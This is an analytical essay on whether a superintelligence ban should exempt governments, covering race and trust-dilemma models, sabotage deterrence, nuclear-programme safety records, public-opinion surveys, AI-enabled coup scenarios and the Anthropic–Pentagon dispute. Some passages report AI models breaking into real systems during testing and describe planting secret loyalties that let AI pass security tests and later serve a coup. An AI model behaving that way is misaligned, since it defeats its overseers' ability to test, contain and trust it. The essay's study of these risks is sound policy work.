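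More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government told them the bill was the wrong approach, according to Stan's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026). Officials are considering narrower measures against the gravest risks. The Cabinet Office rejected an off switch because AI development would continue elsewhere. That is an objection to acting alone, and it applies whether the law binds companies, governments or both.

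China's position is harder to establish. It has called for international cooperation on AI rules, but not for a ban on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have built up the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. Their finding covers only China's public statements and actions, and they add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. Alibaba's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese state wants, since it is only one company. American policy has been inconsistent too, as Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

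### How rivalry reduces caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what a race does to safety. It works like this:

1. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
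3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams choose only how careful to be. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, the team chooses total safety. Teams are therefore less cautious when there are more of them or more enmity between them. A higher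 *μ* makes them more cautious, because a team gains little by cutting safety when skill decides the race.

The other two cases differ in what teams know. If each knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it can be careful when its lead is large and takes almost no precautions when the race is close. With *μ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

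| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing. This is a problem for a government that wants to learn how far its rivals have got, because good intelligence about a close race can make both sides less careful. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that a skilled one wins, and skilled teams take fewer risks.

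The table also shows how a ban that exempts governments might reduce the risk little or not at all. Such a ban could leave two governments with an enmity of 1 in place of five companies with an enmity of 0.5. The risk would then fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew anyone's capability, but stay at 67% if everybody knew everyone's. Having fewer builders lowers the risk, but governments' greater fear of each other's success may cancel most or all of that benefit.

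These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of *μ* and aren't forecasts. The model also gives teams no way to stop, either alone or by agreement, which is the option that matters most for a ban. And it assumes that a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, though some officials might disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

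### Whether racing is in a state's interest

Once stopping is an option, much depends on what a state would do if it knew its rival had stopped. In an example from Carlsmith that uses invented numbers, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a state builds ASI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The state has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but otherwise rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which may not be worth a better position in the world if humanity survives.

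Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to build ASI is a trust dilemma, and they start from the racers' own assumptions that ASI gives a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. On those assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic for the state that built it. Even a project that went to plan would give the few people in charge enormous power at home.

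They see three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war, and none helps the case for racing. If rivals haven't noticed ASI's importance, there is nobody to race against. If the project has to stay secret, its data centres will probably reveal it. If rivals hold off because they expect to win, the race must be so close that the leader has no spare time for safety, which removes the benefit Aschenbrenner hoped to get from a lead.

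Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. This threshold is sensitive to the payoff for racing alone, which is in effect what hawks and doves disagree about. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the state needs to be more than 50% confident. Above 10, racing is always the better choice and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

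Roussel and colleagues try to work out where the change happens. In their model two states each pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes all, the loser gets 0 and a catastrophe costs both sides an amount *C*. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure ASI is possible, their formulas give the following:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
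- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, as in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

When one state is well ahead, the model allows a fourth outcome, in which the leading state pauses and the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. This is the outcome that worries Sacks. Even a leading state that took the risk of losing control seriously might face it if its rival dismissed that risk.

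The states' beliefs about *C* therefore matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order. Since then, an American president has called the fear a hoax. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader like this is possible, and that such a leader would rush regardless of what others did and wouldn't want a mutual slowdown.

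Some advocates of a ban think no country would gain from winning a race to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement. They think a government that understood this would want a treaty for its own protection. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and he wants Britain to ban it at home and then assemble a coalition.

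If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the rival-state argument fails, because a country gains nothing by being first to lose control of an AI. They concede, though, that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong. A payoff table won't persuade a defence minister who believes those odds, so changing the minister's mind will require evidence about alignment.

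### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would let a rival build superintelligence. If one country gets close, the others are in danger whether or not it keeps control of the system, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

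Their ladder of escalation starts with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or spoil a training run. After that, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence is difficult because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and one built deep underground could take three to five times as long to construct, giving saboteurs several more years to interfere.

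A state that exempts itself from the ban might become less secure. Writing the exemption into law would show rivals that the state had reserved the right to build what it forbade to everyone else. They would then have reason to suspect any large classified data centre, even one that only analysed satellite photographs. "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI on similar grounds, arguing that satellites could easily find the site and that China wouldn't wait for the project to succeed.

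Deterrence by sabotage requires governments to spy on AI projects and to be good at disrupting them, perhaps with AI. That supports letting governments develop some cyber weapons, but not letting them build ASI, which the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat would be reliable. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless data centre. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If so, an exempt project would be in most danger of attack just before it succeeded, when its owner would also have the strongest reason to hurry.

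### Before a treaty and under one

The security case is strongest when no treaty exists. Katzke and Futerman describe how an American government might then reason. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it holds back. Because it considers these outcomes equally bad, building looks like the smaller risk, even though building endangers everyone.

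The national security case doesn't require a permanent exemption. A legislature could bind companies at once and bind its armed forces once named rivals accept the same rule. The country then wouldn't have to stop alone, and its rivals would have a reason to agree. The case is also much weaker for a country that isn't a serious contender to build dangerous AI. Britain, for example, has announced no plan for a state project, so it would give up little by banning one.

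An exemption in a treaty is different, because other parties would demand it too. If the United States kept the right to build ASI for defence, China would insist on the same right, and the treaty would permit the rival projects that each country had feared. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally, but the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states had all tested bombs before it was drafted. Nobody has ASI, so there is no equivalent group to exempt.

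A government could still want an exemption in case others cheat. How much it should worry depends on whether inspectors or intelligence agencies can catch the cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's example, even imperfect checks would make holding back the smaller risk if they cut the chance of a Chinese ASI from 20% to below 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty without checks to be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other and carry on. Their own scheme also depends on checks, since they want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

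A withdrawal clause would address much of the remaining worry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. With a similar clause, a government would not have to run its own project in the meantime, because it could leave the ban and start one if it caught a rival cheating. It would need early warning, though, because restarting from nothing could take longer than the rival needs to finish.

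This protection may weaken over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware, which would make a hidden project much harder to find. If governments could no longer tell whether their rivals were complying, each would again have the same reason for an exemption.

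## Would a government project be run more safely than a private one?

Someone who accepts the security case for exempting governments still has to ask how carefully a government would build the AI it bans others from building. As far as anyone can tell, governments can't align very capable AI any better than companies can, so safety would depend heavily on how officials ran the project. Supporters of a state project expect it to be safer because it wouldn't need to make a profit, could guard its work better, could shut down competitors and would have to answer to voters.

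### Profit and other reasons to hurry

AI companies have a reason to cut testing short, because they have little time to earn back what a model costs. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. The essay proposes that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Such a laboratory could hold a model back for a year without going bankrupt.

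Public bodies have reasons other than profit to hurry, though. By January 1986, NASA had promised far more space shuttle flights a year than it could manage. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

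A state AI project would probably have a deadline too, because governments usually start one to beat a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams cut their precautions because they don't want a rival to win, and the model includes no profit motive.

A government project would still involve the profit motive, because governments usually hire contractors, and contractors respond to what they are paid for. When Energy Secretary James Watkins took over the US nuclear weapons complex in 1989, he ordered that at least 51% of its contractors' bonuses depend on safety, health and environmental performance. Until then, the bonuses had mostly rewarded production. Profit can also make a company more careful, since a disaster may drive away customers and bring lawsuits. These pressures are weaker on a government agency, which is harder to sue and can't go out of business.

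### Guarding the system

Security involves two different jobs, keeping thieves and spies away from the model and keeping the model from escaping. Governments have clear advantages at the first, because they can screen staff against intelligence files, prosecute leakers for espionage and put the computers on a military base.

Even so, governments have a poor security record. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The following May, the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The CIA also lost a large collection of its hacking tools, and learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks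 published the material. An internal report in 2017 found that the unit responsible had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. In the last two cases a state agency built dangerous software in secret and failed to secure it, which is close to what people fear from a secret AI project.

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had got into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. No agency has publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, and the NSA declined to comment.

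An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours but couldn't necessarily exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that the agencies were probing their own defences, and that nobody claims an outsider broke in.

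On either account, some of the most heavily guarded networks in the world had flaws that a commercial model could find quickly. A defence ministry therefore can't assume that a classified network would protect a model from theft or contain a hostile AI already running inside it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in a letter that Mythos was "quite good" at such work but not uniquely so, which suggests that other attackers could soon have similar help.

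The remark is little evidence of whether companies would do better. Nobody has published the results of the same test on Anthropic's or OpenAI's networks. The public also doesn't know how serious the flaws were, or what access the testers started with. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to get in. An agency that looks for its own weaknesses can also repair them, which is a point in its favour.

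Putting all the work in one project has mixed effects on security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project would have more resources for security but might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Several projects give spies more people to recruit and more ways to get in. But the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

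None of this does much about containment, since the summer's break-ins came from models under test, with no thief involved.

### Power to stop competitors

A company that slows down to fix a safety problem may lose its customers to one that doesn't. A government can order every company in its territory to stop, so its own project could pause without falling behind domestic competitors. This is probably the best argument for a single state project over several private ones.

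A monopoly at home wouldn't remove foreign competition, however. Forethought treats China's reaction to an American central project as one of the main uncertainties. If China sped up, the American project would have less time for safety. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

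A legislature can stop companies from competing to build dangerous AI without the government building it instead. A ban that binds everybody would stop the same companies and leave no state project to go wrong. So a state project may well be safer than an unregulated private race, but that doesn't make it safer than a universal ban, which is the alternative to exempting governments.

### Accountability and secrecy

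Company executives answer mainly to the company's owners, whereas ministers answer to voters and also face legislative committees, auditors and freedom of information requests. If a public laboratory took reckless risks, citizens could in principle vote out whoever was responsible.

A government that builds AI for its armed forces will understandably want to classify the work so that rivals can't copy it. A few legislators may receive briefings, but voters, journalists and most scientists won't. Companies keep secrets too, yet outsiders have been able to examine them to some extent. METR's staff read Anthropic's internal risk assessment and then said publicly that it was inadequate for ruling out misalignment. A government could show a classified project to similar experts, but they would need security clearances and probably couldn't publish what they found.

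Competitors also learn from one another's disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and found that its own models had broken into real systems, only after OpenAI disclosed what happened at Hugging Face. A single secret project would have no rival's disclosure to prompt such a review.

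Some government bodies are open about their failures. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of its July incident and an investigation of the causes. But the institute's job is to find dangers and warn people about them, so it is a poor guide to how an intelligence service would behave after losing control of a system it had never disclosed.

### Borrowing the companies' people and models

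Government and industry are hardly separate builders of AI, although the comparison so far has treated them that way. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on commercial technology. According to Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025), they were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, and Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew of OpenAI.

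Agencies depend on company models even when the government is in a dispute with the company. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military uses of Anthropic's models, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model anyway. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for all its customers. The Next Web reports that the NSA still had permission to use Mythos on classified networks.

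*Soft Nationalization* argues that the US government is unlikely to start a separate project like the Manhattan Project, because the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. The government would more plausibly extend its control over the existing laboratories gradually. If so, a state project would employ largely the same engineers, with the same training methods and habits. Officials could add guards and remove the need to sell products, but they couldn't expect the safety culture to change immediately.

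It would also be harder to say who was responsible. Engineers at NASA's contractor knew about the danger, but their warning failed in the company's dealings with the agency.

### State programmes that regulated themselves

No government has run a large frontier AI project in public view, so the best available evidence comes from other dangerous technologies, most obviously the US nuclear weapons complex. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission ran the complex and made its safety rules, and the Department of Energy later inherited both jobs. When Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to license commercial reactors, it left most of the weapons complex outside the new agency's authority.

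Rocky Flats, a government plant about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the soil for years. The public learned that plutonium had spread beyond the plant largely because Edward Martell, an outside chemist, took soil samples after the second fire. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, an unusual action by one part of a government against another. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The cleanup took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

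Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium from 1944 to 1987. Between 1944 and 1972 it released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. The plant deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of this in December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, by processing fuel that had cooled for far less time than usual, so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. People living downwind learned of the releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents. Hanford still has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, which have leaked about a million gallons, and finishing the cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

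Government biology laboratories have had accidents as well. In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax samples with a method it hadn't properly tested, then sent them to other laboratories that weren't equipped for live anthrax. The agency initially estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed, but nobody fell ill. The CDC helped to run the national programme for controlling dangerous pathogens, though inspectors from the Department of Agriculture checked the CDC's own laboratories. A year later the Pentagon found that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent live anthrax to 86 laboratories over about a decade, believing it was dead. A private laboratory in Maryland had noticed the problem. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a far deadlier accident.

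Private operators have caused disasters too, so a list of state failures proves little by itself. Scientists have estimated how much iodine-131 escaped from several nuclear sites, which allows a rough comparison between state and private operators.

| Site | Operator | Outside regulator | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1944–72 | US government, through contractors | None | About 740,000 |
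| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private company | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 15 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | No independent one | About 48 million |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Private company | Agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | About 3 million to 14 million |

Independent regulation fits these figures better than ownership does, though four cases can't establish much and the sites differed in many other ways. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which American regulators required of commercial reactors, while Hanford's early processing plants had no filters to catch the iodine. The private company at Fukushima released more than Hanford did, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulator.

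In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that a government-funded institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine company, and infected cattle nearby. Investigators thought the virus had most likely escaped through leaky drains. The institute, Merial and the environment department had known that the drains needed work but hadn't agreed on who would pay. The department also had a conflict of interest, because it both licensed the site and helped fund the research there.

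The best evidence for trusting a government programme to regulate itself comes from the US Navy. Its nuclear propulsion office designs and oversees the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, does much of its work in secret and needs no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, insisted on strict training and personal responsibility, and his successors serve eight-year terms, which outlast most political deadlines.

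### How far this carries over to AI

The physical dangers of plutonium differ from those of AI. Plutonium contaminates the ground around a plant and stays there for others to measure, whereas an AI system could copy itself to another country in minutes. Hanford's operators also polluted at a time when private companies were dumping plenty of toxic waste, and people remember the worst examples in any field. Nobody has counted all state and private projects and their accidents, so we can't calculate an accident rate for either from the cases above.

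The way the organisations behaved may carry over to AI. At Rocky Flats and Hanford, the same body was responsible for output and for safety, secrecy hid the harm, and much of the correction came from outside. An exempt AI project would have the same combined responsibilities and secrecy from the start, and its exemption would remove much of the outside correction. The Navy managed with similar arrangements, but it runs the same few types of reactor for decades and understands how they fail. AI developers replace their models every few months and can't yet explain much of what the models do, so the Navy's record would be hard to repeat. A state project might also get a leader like Rickover, but a statute can't guarantee one.

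Companies have a shorter record with AI, which includes this year's break-ins, and it isn't reassuring either. The history supports having independent inspectors oversee whoever is allowed to build it, and gives little reason to assume that government officials don't need that oversight.

### Whom people trust

Public opinion can show whether voters are likely to accept a state monopoly, but not who would build AI more safely, because most people have never seen how either a government or a private laboratory works.

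Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and published the results in 2019. They found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, about the same share as for university researchers.

Recent surveys have asked several versions of the question. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about both developing and using AI, but not about the military. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

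| Survey | Measure | Government or military | Companies | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, advanced economies | At least moderate confidence "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" | Government 58% | Big technology companies 64% | Universities and research institutions, 85% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, emerging economies | The same | Government 65% | Big technology companies 84% | Universities and research institutions, 88% |
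| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Federal government 20% | AI companies 15% | Independent experts, 43% |
| Morning Consult | Most trusted on AI decisions | Military 14% | AI companies 14% | Independent scientific or ethics review board, 22% |

Governments trail companies in two rows of the table, lead slightly in another and tie in the last, so small differences in the question seem to matter. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although more people distrusted than trusted each of them. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that 52% of voters considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% had chosen technology companies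 and 58% government.

Opinions also follow party politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

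Many people would prefer that neither governments nor companies building advanced AI make the decision to build it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI." For both expert-level and superhuman AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing it came fourth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, sponsored the survey. Respondents were shown arguments on both sides. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

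In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came closest to asking about a state project. They asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who named someone, more than half wanted a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government or private firms acting alone. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government, and also more likely to choose private firms.

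## What a government could do with a monopoly on advanced AI

Suppose a state project avoids every accident and builds a very capable AI that does what its owners want. If the law has stopped everyone else from building such systems, the government alone holds a technology that Scher and colleagues think could give its owner unrivalled power. Whether a country could live with that depends on what keeps its rulers in check today. One check is that they need other people to carry out their orders.

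### Rulers need people who obey

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back. Enough legislators got into the chamber to vote the decree down, 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited the decree's defeat partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

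Repression also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, as well as a large network of informants. Staff had to open the letters and listen to the tapes, and any of them could leak, slack off or change sides. An AI system that could read every message in a country would need only a small staff. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, a general strike would put much less pressure on the government.

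Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten commanders to obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If ten copies of one AI model took the commanders' place, the chance would be roughly 70%, because copies of a model tend to respond alike to the same order.

The 3% is too low for real commanders, who watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. The 70% may also be too low, because a ruler can test a model's obedience in simulations and retrain it until it passes, which nobody can do with a general. But a model that reliably refused illegal orders would make the coup almost impossible. An AI army could therefore be much easier or much harder to turn against a country than a human one, depending on who decides which orders it refuses.

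### "AI-Enabled Coups"

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the nonprofit Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes several ways this might happen.

The simplest way for a head of state or military commander to seize power is to openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that person. No single step has to look like a coup, since each replacement may save money or keep troops out of danger, and the people being replaced already answered to the same office.

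Someone inside an AI project could also give its systems a secret loyalty, training them to serve that person while seeming to serve everybody. Military robots built this way could pass the army's security tests and then take part in a coup after the army deployed them. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without further human help.

In the last route, a few senior people in a project or a government have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion. They use these systems to build their power until they can take over, and may not need an army at the start.

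A ban that exempted one government would give it exclusive access by law. It would also make open replacement easier, because the ruler's opponents would have no comparable AI. The effect on secret loyalties is less clear. A rogue engineer or executive can plant one in a company or a ministry, so closing the companies would leave fewer places to do it. But if someone corrupted the only remaining project, nobody outside it would have an equally capable system to help detect the secret loyalty.

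These scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power and that obeys whoever is staging the coup. Open replacement also requires governments to put such AI in charge of weapons and administration. That may be further off than the AI itself, because holding a capital city takes physical force and no army is known to have robots that could do it.

An AI system can't both obey a dictator and escape everyone's control, so the two dangers partly exclude each other. But legislators have to write the law before they know which danger they face. Exempting governments turns out well only if alignment succeeds and the people in charge either behave responsibly or can be forced to.

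Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards meant to stop AI projects and governments from misusing advanced AI. They say AI projects should set and enforce rules against helping anyone carry out a coup, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has sole use of them. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

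A single exempt project couldn't satisfy the last of these, because no independent suppliers would be left. In the invented example, if the ten AI commanders came from three suppliers whose models decided independently, the chance that all ten would obey would fall from 70% to 34%. A legislature could try to get the same benefit by setting up rival state laboratories, but each extra laboratory would add another chance of losing control. It could instead require the project to give the courts, auditors and opposition parties access to the same model, but the executive would still run the computers and could cut off that access in a crisis.

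### One project or several

Concentration of power was also the deciding concern for Hadshar and Davidson, who leaned against a single Western project in their research note for Forethought, which they described as rough. They also worried that such a project would reduce innovation. But they thought it might ease the race with China if it widened the American lead enough.

Several companies might concentrate power less than a single government project would, because they compete for customers. Newspapers, law firms and opposition parties can therefore buy AI that is not far behind the best. A secret government project has no customers, so the gap between its AI and everyone else's could become very large. Forethought recommends working to improve whichever arrangement the West ends up with, rather than making a merger more likely.

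A serious counterargument is that private holders of such a technology could be just as dangerous. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and sometimes shareholders can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to a coup, two of which are open to a company's executives. Having several companies doesn't prevent this danger for long if one pulls far ahead or if they all sell to the same ruler.

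A constitution also restrains a government in ways it doesn't restrain a private company acting on its own. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish people for what they say, and the Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away their liberty or property. A citizen who thinks the government has misused its AI can ask a judge to stop it.

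Courts, however, rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Constitutional limits are therefore strongest while the government depends on human officials, and they could weaken if AI replaced those officials. In 2026 the government still depended on human officials, and a dispute over military AI tested how well the limits worked.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic willingly supplied the US military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon had been using special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous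 warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. For example, US agencies already buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

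The Pentagon announced no plan for mass surveillance of Americans, but it objected to letting a contractor decide the matter. At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

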